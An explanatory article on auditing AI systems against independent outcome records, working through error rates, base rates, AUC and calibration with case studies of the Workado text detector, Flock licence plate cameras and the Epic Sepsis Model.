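# Auditing AI Systems by Their Actual Outcomes: Checking Performance and Bias Against Independent Records

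## What is an outcome audit, and what is it checked against?

An outcome audit compares what an AI system did in actual use with an independent record of what was true or what happened afterwards. When a police camera flags a passing car as stolen, for instance, the auditor looks for a record that shows whether it was. Auditors call the best available record of the right answer the ground truth. They compare it with the system's log, the automatic record of its inputs, outputs and actions.

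Outcome audits are needed because AI systems now sort job applicants, score patients and flag suspected fraud, and the people affected seldom learn whether the system was right. A rejected applicant, for example, does not find out how well they would have done the job. The public mostly has to rely on claims about how well these systems work.

The word "audit" covers much more than checking such claims. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against a standard or regulation, and for AI it includes ethics, security and transparency as well as performance. Outcome audits address the narrower question of whether a system suits the setting in which people use it and performs as claimed. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration puts this question first in its list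 for auditors in *Independent Evaluations* (2024).

### Three kinds of self-report

A self-report is any account of a system's performance that comes from the system itself, its vendor or its operator (the organisation that runs it). One small product provides an example of each.

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. In an August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, traced that figure to a test in an undergraduate thesis. Students in Norway had built the underlying model, trained it on research abstracts (half by people, half by ChatGPT) and tested it on texts kept out of the training. The model did very well on academic prose, but Workado's customers were pasting in marketing copy. The students had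 also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and their model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

The FTC also alleged that Workado had wrongly advertised training on blog posts and Wikipedia. But even if the rest of the advertising had been true, the 98.3% figure would have misled customers, because it applied to a different kind of text from theirs. Rates are also easy to mislabel. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general text, but in the complaint that figure is the share of AI-written text that the model correctly identified.

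The second kind of self-report is the system's own score or status message. Workado's tool highlighted some sentences in red, with a note that the passage "reads very robotic" and so had a higher chance of being AI-generated. The note adds no evidence that the model is right, because it only restates the model's output, which is based on the wording alone, without information about who typed it. Similarly, a software agent's "task complete" message may mean only that the program reached the last step of its procedure.

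The third is the operator's compliance report. Workado was an operator as well as a vendor because it ran the detector on its own website. The FTC's final order of August 2025 requires it to file a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years. The order governs what Workado may advertise but sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado could truthfully list the adverts it had withdrawn, the customers it had emailed and the evidence it had on file without showing how often the detector is wrong.

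Self-reports still have value. The NTIA notes that organisations have better access to their own material than outsiders do, and that internal evaluation is currently more mature than external evaluation. It also warns that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

### The steps of an outcome audit

Suppose a city benefits office uses a model to flag claims in which the applicant has understated their income, and the vendor advertises 93% accuracy. The office and all its numbers are invented. An auditor would audit the model roughly as follows.

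1. State the claim precisely: 93% of which decisions, over what period, with which version of the model?
2. Define the unit. If the unit is a claim, somebody who files every month counts twelve times a year; if it is a person, once.
3. Obtain the log of every claim that the model scored, including the ones it let through. A list of flagged claims alone cannot show what the model missed.
4. Obtain ground truth from another source. Here that could be the tax authority's income records. The caseworkers' own decisions would be a poor choice, because the caseworkers had seen the flags when they decided.
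5. Match the log to the ground truth, claim by claim, and report how many claims found no match. If the matching fails for people who have changed their surname, the audit loses mostly married women.
6. Compute the error rates.
7. Attach a range of uncertainty to each rate.
8. Repeat the calculation for each group of people whose treatment is in question.

The first five steps take most of the work and most of the judgement. The arithmetic afterwards is short.

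### The error table

Suppose the auditor matches 1,000 claims and sorts them by what the model did and what the tax records show.

| | Income understated | Income correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of claims that the model got right, (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%. This confirms the vendor's figure. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the model flagged, 45 / 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of understated claims that it missed, 20 / 100, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that were right, 80 / 125, or 64%.

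An honest applicant wants to know the false positive rate, which is the risk of being wrongly flagged. Here 45 of the 900 honest claims were flagged, or one in twenty. Those same 45 claims make up more than a third of the 125 flags, so a caseworker who reviews flagged files is more interested in the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct.

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the condition the model is meant to detect is actually present, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Accuracy depends heavily on the base rate, so a model that never flagged anyone in this office would be 90% accurate.

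All these rates come from one batch of claims, and another batch would give slightly different ones. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty this creates. Auditors usually report a 95% interval, which they calculate by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For a rate p based on n independent cases, a common approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Accuracy is based on all 1,000 claims, so its interval is narrow, from 92% to 95%. The false negative rate is based on only the 100 understated claims, so its interval is wider, from about 12% to 28%. These intervals account only for chance differences between samples, not for errors in the tax records, which a larger sample would not correct.

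Splitting the table by group makes the counts even smaller. Suppose women and men each filed 450 of the 900 correct claims, and the model wrongly flagged 30 of the women's and 15 of the men's. The false positive rates are 6.7% for women and 3.3% for men, so the model flags women's correct claims twice as often. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from about half a percentage point to six points, so the auditor can be fairly confident that a gap exists but much less confident about its size.

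A recent experiment suggests that more cases would settle that sooner than a look inside the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data and simulated an auditor estimating how far each model's average prediction differed between two groups. They varied the number of queries (from 4 to 100), the auditor's access to the model's inner workings, and the size of the network the auditor could use to make the estimate. Queries and computing power mattered more than inside access. This result carries over to outcome audits only in part, because the models were tiny and a gap in average predictions, unlike a gap in error rates, can be measured without ground truth. The pattern also reversed when the task was to catch a developer who tampers with the model's answers, where inside access was decisive.

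### Thresholds, ranking and calibration

Most such models produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the office flags claims that score above a threshold it chooses. With a lower threshold, the model would catch more of the 100 understated claims but wrongly flag more of the 900 correct ones. Every figure in the table therefore applies to one threshold. If a vendor quotes a false positive rate from one threshold and a false negative rate from another, the office cannot get both rates at once.

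The AUC (area under the curve) avoids the choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of true cases caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen understated claim scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. The office's claims form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one understated and one correct claim. If the understated claim scores higher in 81,000 of them and lower in the rest, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

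The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If every score were halved, the AUC would stay at 0.9, but a claim scored at 60% would drop to 30%. Calibration checks whether the scores match the actual rates. Of all the claims that a well-calibrated model scores at about 20%, about 20% turn out to be understated. Calibration is not enough by itself either. A model that scored every claim in this office at 10%, the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which files to open.

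### Where the method came from

Social scientists audited people long before anyone audited software. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) explains that researchers use audit studies mainly where surveys and interviews would draw socially acceptable answers. Few landlords, for example, will tell an interviewer that they turn away Black tenants.

The classic design is the paired test. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) describes how it works. Researchers draw a random sample of housing advertisements and recruit two testers for each, one white and one from a minority group. They assign the pair similar incomes and household details so that both are equally qualified for the home. The testers contact the agent separately, follow the same script, and independently record what the agent told and showed them.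 A consistent difference in treatment over many pairs is evidence of discrimination. In the 2012 US national study, tests in which the white homebuyer saw more homes than their Black partner were 9 percentage points more common than tests in which the Black homebuyer saw more.

Oh and Yinger date the first paired tests to the 1950s, when scholars worked with community groups. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) also describes these activist roots and reports that some scholars think the method later drifted away from them.

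*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) extended audit studies to software. It places the origin of such studies later, with US government economists in the 1970s. Its opening example is SABRE, the flight-booking system American Airlines used to move its own flights up travel agents' screens. Sandvig and colleagues proposed five ways to audit an online platform: read its code, survey its users, send it automated queries, create fake user accounts, or recruit real people as testers. They thought the last was the most promising. They argued that code rarely contains a line that discriminates openly, and that harm may appear only when the code runs on particular data. They distrusted surveys because people misreport their own behaviour, in some research as much as half the time.

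Like a paired test, an outcome audit does not rely on the audited party's description of itself. But it also needs ground truth, a separate record of the right answer for each case, because it uses real cases that differ from one another in many ways. A paired test doesn't need this record because the researchers make the two applicants equal by design.

### Who does the auditing

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the field, calls auditors first-party if they are the developer's own staff, second-party if they are contractors, and third-party if they have no contract with the company. Elsewhere in auditing, "second party" commonly means a customer who inspects a supplier, and that case matters for AI too. A hospital that buys a model and tests it on its own patients has a stake in the result, and it holds records that both the developer and a disinterested outsider lack.

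Each kind of auditor has limitations. Staff can see everything and can get a fault repaired, but companies seldom publish what their staff find. One exception is an internal Amazon review that became public in 2018. It found that an experimental hiring algorithm discriminated against women. Contractors get access on terms that the client helps to write. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, was criticized for misrepresenting the results of an audit it had commissioned and for putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders such as journalists and academics can publish freely, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that they can typically test only a system's inputs and outputs.

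*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits that examine whole AI systems rather than single components. It found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that more than 66% were concepts or proposals.

### Benchmarks and document reviews

Two other exercises are often mistaken for evidence about outcomes. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers that developers use to score a model, usually before release. A benchmark has ground truth but doesn't include the cases the system handles in real use, as Workado's customers discovered. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency NIST point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that many AI systems can respond differently to the same input at different times.

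Benchmark scores can also rise for the wrong reasons, such as test material leaking into the training data. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that this had happened with GPT-4 and several standard benchmarks. The essay also describes how Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and ran the engine differently during it. An outcome audit is harder to game in this way because its test cases are the system's ordinary work.

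An outcome audit is also slower, because the outcomes have to happen first. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that for deployed systems the true answers may arrive late or never, and Rao and colleagues found that methods for measuring AI after release were still immature. Results can also go out of date, so an error rate should be reported with its date and the system's version number. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI developers, caution that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or its users change their habits.

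A document review examines policies, design records or code. Some researchers call this a process audit and contrast it with a technology-oriented audit, a distinction that *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) adopts. In 2020, for example, pymetrics, another candidate-screening company, gave a team from Northeastern University its source code, documentation and representative data to audit. The company paid for the work, but according to the team's account in *Algorithm Audits*, the researchers kept the right to publish and did not reveal their tests in advance. They mainly examined whether the code faithfully applied the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. An auditor can check that from code and documents, but would need the employers' own records to learn whom they went on to hire and whether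 the candidates the software favoured did the job well.

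## How can a high accuracy figure go with mostly wrong alerts?

Police in Roseville, California, use roadside Flock Safety cameras to look for stolen cars. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software reads each licence plate and checks it against a hot list, a police database of plates linked to stolen cars and other serious crimes. Police get an alert when a plate matches. Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of plate characters correctly in optimal conditions (quoted in Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*, 2026).

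The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 (29%) were correct matches.

Both sets of numbers could be right, because Flock's figure is a share of characters and the department's is a share of alerts. Getting from one to the other takes two steps of arithmetic.

### From characters to plates

Most California cars have seven-character plates, and the software has to get every character right to read the plate correctly. If it read 96% of characters correctly and its errors were independent, it would read about 75% of plates correctly (0.96⁷) and misread about one in four.

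This calculation is only an illustration because it assumes that errors are independent, and real errors are not. Mud or a blurred photograph can spoil several characters at once, which concentrates the errors on fewer plates. With 4% of characters wrong, the share of fully correct plates could be anywhere from 72%, if every error fell on a different plate, to 96%, if every character on a misread plate were wrong.

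Flock has published other figures in different units. Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by a public relations firm that advises technology companies, lists claims that the cameras detect over 98% of passing plates and identify the issuing state correctly over 97% of the time. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026), from a legal group that represents residents suing two cities over plate readers, quotes Flock as claiming to capture 93 of every 100 plates. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, quotes 99%. The last two figures would agree if 99% were the rate per character on a seven-character plate, since 0.99⁷ is about 93%. But according to Red Banyan, Flock has not published its method or sample size, so a buyer cannot tell whether it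 is.

The change of unit explains only part of the gap. Even in the worst case above, the cameras would read 72% of plates correctly, but only 29% of Roseville's alerts were correct.

### From plates to alerts

The rest of the gap comes from the low base rate. Very few passing cars are wanted, so even a tiny rate of false alerts among the others can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

Suppose the cameras make 10 million reads, 500 of them of wanted cars. The system catches 416 of those 500 and wrongly flags 0.01% of the other reads. These numbers are invented, except for the 416.

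| | Wanted | Not wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 416 | 1,000 | 1,416 |
| No alert | 84 | 9,998,500 | 9,998,584 |
| Total | 500 | 9,999,500 | 10,000,000 |

This system classifies 99.99% of reads correctly, but 71% of its alerts are wrong. If wanted cars were ten times as common and the cameras performed the same, there would be 4,160 correct alerts and still about 1,000 false ones, so only 19% of alerts would be wrong.

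A camera could misread a quarter of all plates and still wrongly flag only one car in 10,000, because a misread causes an alert only if the wrong string of characters happens to be on the hot list. In this example, 2.5 million misreads would produce 1,000 false alerts, or one for every 2,500 misreads. The rest would match nothing and go unnoticed. Hughes calculates that a 99% accurate system scanning 20 billion vehicles a month makes 200 million mistakes, but most of them would never reach a police officer.

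Some false alerts involve no misreading. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Flock's explanation of how a hot-list entry for 34 DTM matched the plate 34 10 DTM. The system is designed to accept partial matches because police sometimes have only part of a plate. Accepting partial matches has much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

The department's published figures do not include the total number of reads by Roseville's cameras, so its false positive rate is unknown, but national numbers allow a rough estimate. Flock's cameras make about 20 billion scans a month, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026), and a volunteer project cited in Security Management's *Clocking Flock* puts the number of cameras at over 100,000. That is at most about 200,000 scans per camera per month. CBS News reported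 that Roseville had 10 cameras and approval for 10 more. At the national average, 10 to 20 cameras would make 48 to 96 million scans in two years, and the 1,011 misread alerts would be one in every 47,000 to 95,000 scans.

That estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, since Roseville's traffic may be far from average, but it suggests that the 10 million in the table is too low. A higher total would make the false positive rate even smaller, but 71% of the alerts would still be wrong.

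### Flock's reply

Flock blamed the misreads partly on Roseville's "particularly unique deployment". The city's hardware was older, and its cameras were higher and farther from the traffic than the company recommends. The city had also chosen to photograph only the backs of cars to avoid capturing faces.

This probably explains some of the misreads, and Flock had claimed 96% only for optimal conditions. But Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* objects that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment and could have replaced the old cameras. Better cameras might not have been enough, since halving the false positive rate in the table would still leave 500 false alerts to 416 correct ones.

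Flock also says that Roseville's cameras have improved significantly since then. The department disputes this, and Techdirt notes that the company has offered no evidence. Red Banyan reports that in April 2025 a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong. A single week mentioned in a complaint is a poor sample, and the cameras may have improved after it. The department could settle this by repeating its 2023–24 count on recent alerts.

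Flock says on its website that only nine of every million alerts are flagged as inaccurate, a figure Security Management could not verify. At that rate, it would take about 112 million alerts to produce as many errors as Roseville found in 1,427. The most likely explanation is that Flock counts only flagged errors. If an officer sees that an alert is wrong and ignores it, the error may never enter Flock's count.

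### Why no misread led to a stop

The department reports that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest, which is believable given its procedure. When an alert arrives, a dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hot list and contacts the agency that listed the car to confirm that it is still wanted. Officers then look for the car, read the plate themselves and repeat it to the dispatcher. They may stop the driver only after the department has confirmed that the criminal violation is still active.

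Still, the department reported the zero itself, and unlike the 71%, the zero makes the department look good. An outside auditor would want to compare the alerts with the department's records of traffic stops.

California law does not require such checks. Jalopnik, citing the Policing Project at New York University, lists six states that do. Ohio is not one of them. In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 as a 2. According to the Institute for Justice, officers detained the innocent driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

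The checks also take up staff time. Roseville's dispatchers dealt with about ten misreads a week. Some involved the same car, so the 1,011 misreads affected fewer than 1,011 drivers. The cameras read a 9 on one driver's plate as an 8 at least six times, and Jalopnik reports that officers now know to ignore alerts for that plate. They could therefore miss the wanted car, whose plate does have the 8, if it drives past.

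### Wanted cars that raise no alert

The department counted only the cars that set off an alert, which are the top row of the error table, so its count can't be used to calculate a false negative rate. The 84 missed cars in the table above are a guess. If we guess instead that only a perfect read could trigger a correct alert, and the cameras read 75% of plates perfectly, then 416 correct alerts would imply about 555 wanted cars, of which about 140 were missed.

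The cameras certainly missed some cars. Techdirt describes at least two cases in which they failed to record suspects' vehicles, and police complain of repeated missed reads in emails quoted in Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026). A product manager at Flock replied that the company was building a tool to detect missed cars automatically, so that it would not have to rely on customers to report them. Customers can report only the misses they find out about, for example when other evidence shows that a suspect took a certain road, so their reports can't establish how often the cameras miss cars.

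To measure the rate, an auditor needs a list of cars that passed the camera, made without using the camera. One way is to drive cars with known plates past it and count how many it reads correctly. Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* (2026) similarly advises buyers comparing vendors to set up two cameras on the same lanes and measure capture rate and accuracy at different speeds, in different weather and with different types of plate. Another way is to have people watch a few hours of separate video and write down every plate. In Roseville, the auditor would have to compare that list with the camera's reads within 60 days, after which the city deletes the data.

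Neither test would replace the count of alerts, because the share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how common wanted cars are.

### Los Angeles: correct reads, wrong records

In Roseville's count, a "correct match" means the software read the plate correctly. The driver may still be innocent, because the hot list can be wrong. A 2026 audit in Los Angeles found hot list errors of this kind.

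The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the city police's automated licence plate readers (ALPRs) made 210,568,103 reads. The Inspector General could follow up only the alerts from cameras inside patrol cars, which a different company, Axon, supplies. Those cameras produced about 50,180 alerts, many of them duplicates, for 5,911 different plates. Police recovered 337 stolen vehicles. In another 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the plate matched the hot list, but an investigation found the car was not stolen.

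Officers had confirmed every plate, so those 161 errors came from the records, not from misreads. The Inspector General points to delays in updating the records, which can leave a plate on the list after the police have found the car and returned it. Only the agency that made an entry in the state database can remove it, so Los Angeles police cannot remove a car that another city's police listed. In a response quoted in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, the department said such errors "generally" come from late updates by other jurisdictions or by vehicle owners. The department has an interest in saying so. Late updates are still the most likely main cause, but the review doesn't include a count of how many of the 161 errors were out-of-date entries and how many were other mistakes, such as typing errors.

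The review also doesn't show that misreads are rare in Los Angeles. Officers can mark an alert as incorrect, but the findings don't include how many were marked that way.

Some news reports misread the audit. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gave Flock's cameras a 32.3% error rate, but the alerts came from Axon's cameras. That rate is the 161 false alerts divided by the total of false alerts and the 337 recoveries. Dividing by all 5,911 plates would give 2.7%, which is no more reliable. For 4,575 of the plates, the recorded outcome is "no action taken", which the software also enters by default when an officer selects nothing. The Inspector General warns that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did. 404 Media reported that police had pulled over 161 innocent people, but the audit counts alerts and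 does not show how many led to a stop.

More accurate cameras would have prevented many of Roseville's errors but none of these 161. The Institute for Justice found a similar mix when it collected 27 cases since 2018 in which police wrongly stopped or arrested someone after a plate reader alert. Machine error caused about a third, and the rest involved human mistakes such as entering the wrong plate. Those cases come from news stories and court records, so the proportions are only a rough guide. The only place the institute found that regularly publishes such errors is Oak Park, Illinois. Police there typically released the driver in a third or more of Flock-prompted stops because of data problems.

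In Roseville, the dispatcher's call to the agency that listed the car should catch out-of-date entries before a stop. The department's figures do not show how many of the 416 correct matches were cars that nobody was looking for any more.

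## How do hospital records test a vendor's claim about its model?

Hospitals can count the cases a model missed, because their software stores low risk scores along with high ones and patients' records later show who fell ill. The Roseville police counted only the cars that set off an alert, so they could not tell how many wanted cars their cameras missed.

Researchers have used hospital records many times to check the Epic Sepsis Model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague.

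Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model uses data from a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that Epic's documentation listed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it.

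### The 2021 Michigan audit

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked that claim against 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical centre. The model's AUC was 0.63.

The hospital's system had stored every score with the time it was calculated. The researchers used the rest of each patient's record to decide whether the patient had developed sepsis and, if so, when. They dropped scores calculated after onset, which came too late to predict sepsis, and kept the highest remaining score for each hospitalization. They counted a hospitalization as flagged if that score was 6 or more, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

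| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it flagged 18% of all hospitalizations. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis and its timing, but that its analysis wasn't wrong.

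Epic disputed the findings. In a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before they start using the model. It said a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses.

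The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, because AUC measures performance across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases. There was probably little room for tuning, since Dutta and colleagues describe the first version's coefficients as static.

Epic's better argument was that the model is meant to find patients whom doctors would otherwise overlook. Epic said the model would probably have identified 183 such patients in the Michigan data. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis but had not received timely antibiotics. This may be the most useful number in the audit for a hospital, because it counts the cases in which an alert could have helped. But the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in all, about 38 for each of those 183 patients.

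The company added that its customers have "complete transparency" into the model. Outsiders have less, because Epic's own accuracy figures are in documents that Patel and colleagues mark as requiring institutional access.

### Scores that rise after treatment starts

Doctors often act on a suspicion of sepsis before the patient formally meets the criteria for it. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so an order for antibiotics could raise the score. If the patient met the criteria an hour later, an auditor would find a high score logged before onset and count it as a success, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and learned nothing from the score.

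Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the cut-off time for a model's scores affects its measured performance. They evaluated the model three times on the same log of 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, and used an earlier cut-off each time. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), if that order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

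| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order or the criteria, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.87 looks excellent, but it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. With the earliest cut-off, the model did no better than guessing. That cut-off affected most sepsis patients, because in 85% of their hospitalizations at least one of the orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

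Having less information in the record early in a stay can explain part of the fall, since it would make any model less accurate. Among the sepsis patients, the median number of laboratory and medication orders on file was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. To test this explanation, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. So early prediction is hard in general, and Epic's model also seems to have depended on the doctors' actions.

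Using each patient's highest score may also have led the audit to understate the model's performance. Sepsis patients met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while the other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours. A longer stay gives more chances of a high score, so this method probably made some patients without sepsis look riskier than they did at any comparable point in their stay.

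Results from Houston support the same conclusion. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Overall, 31.4% of alerts were correct if any sepsis during the hospital stay counted, and 7.6% were correct if the sepsis had to begin within six hours after the alert. The 7.6% is uncertain because the paper gives two counts of patients whose alert came in the six hours before onset, 550 and 1,126, and the percentage is based on the smaller one.

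### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, gradient-boosted trees, which combines many small decision rules. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the first version.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. All four had tuned the model to their own patients. To make the results comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

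| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold | False positive rate | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

This time the vendor's claim held up. Epic had told the researchers in a video meeting that version 2 reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites, and only Michigan fell slightly below that range. Even so, at least 74% of flagged patients at every site did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

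The timing problem was also smaller. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases the model caught, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

Dutta and colleagues got a less clear result when they tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. Excluding scores calculated after the first antibiotic or culture order made no difference under the definition of sepsis that the model was trained on. Excluding scores calculated after the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. That is still far better than chance, but the drop suggests that some of the accuracy comes from scores calculated after a doctor had begun to worry.

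The 60% catch rate in the four-system study also excludes some patients. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and discarded those scores, along with any patient who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count those cases as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

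### Why results differ between hospitals

Version 2 may not account for the whole improvement from 0.63 in the 2021 audit to 0.92 at MetroHealth, because the two studies looked at different kinds of patients. The 2021 audit covered people admitted to hospital, while the four-system study also included people who came to the emergency department and went home.

Many emergency patients have conditions that look nothing like sepsis, such as a sprained ankle. A model can easily rank these patients below the sepsis patients, which raises its AUC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.89 across all encounters there but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

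Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients, which is a fairer comparison. The first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, below version 2 at every site. Version 2 is therefore better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

Patel and colleagues pooled the published audits of the first version and got an average AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies entirely above that interval. The average covers 11 sets of results, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Nearly all of that spread reflects real differences between sites rather than chance, so a hospital can't learn much from the average about how the model will do on its own wards.

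The pool's 922,754 cases also come from just three studies. Two are the Michigan studies described above, whose dates overlap, so some patients probably count twice. The third supplied the other nine hospitals and 87% of the cases. Dutta and colleagues cite two higher AUCs for the first version, 0.83 and 0.77, from studies outside the pool.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in the nine-hospital study, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. Sepsis may be harder to pick out among people who are already very sick, which could help explain the variation in the model's performance. Version 2 showed a similar pattern at Mass General Brigham, where its AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department,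 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

Thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, and Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught less than 60%. Wong et al. and Patel et al. therefore both advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients before relying on it.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

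A model that updates every 15 minutes produces hundreds of scores during a long stay. An auditor can reduce them to one result per patient or judge each score separately.

Suppose a model raises alerts 3, 10 and 20 hours after a patient is admitted, and the patient develops sepsis at hour 26. An audit that counts each patient once would record one success. An audit that counts each prediction might check whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each alert, and would record one correct alert and two false ones. If another patient's score stays above the threshold all day but the patient never develops sepsis, the first audit would record one error and the second would record dozens.

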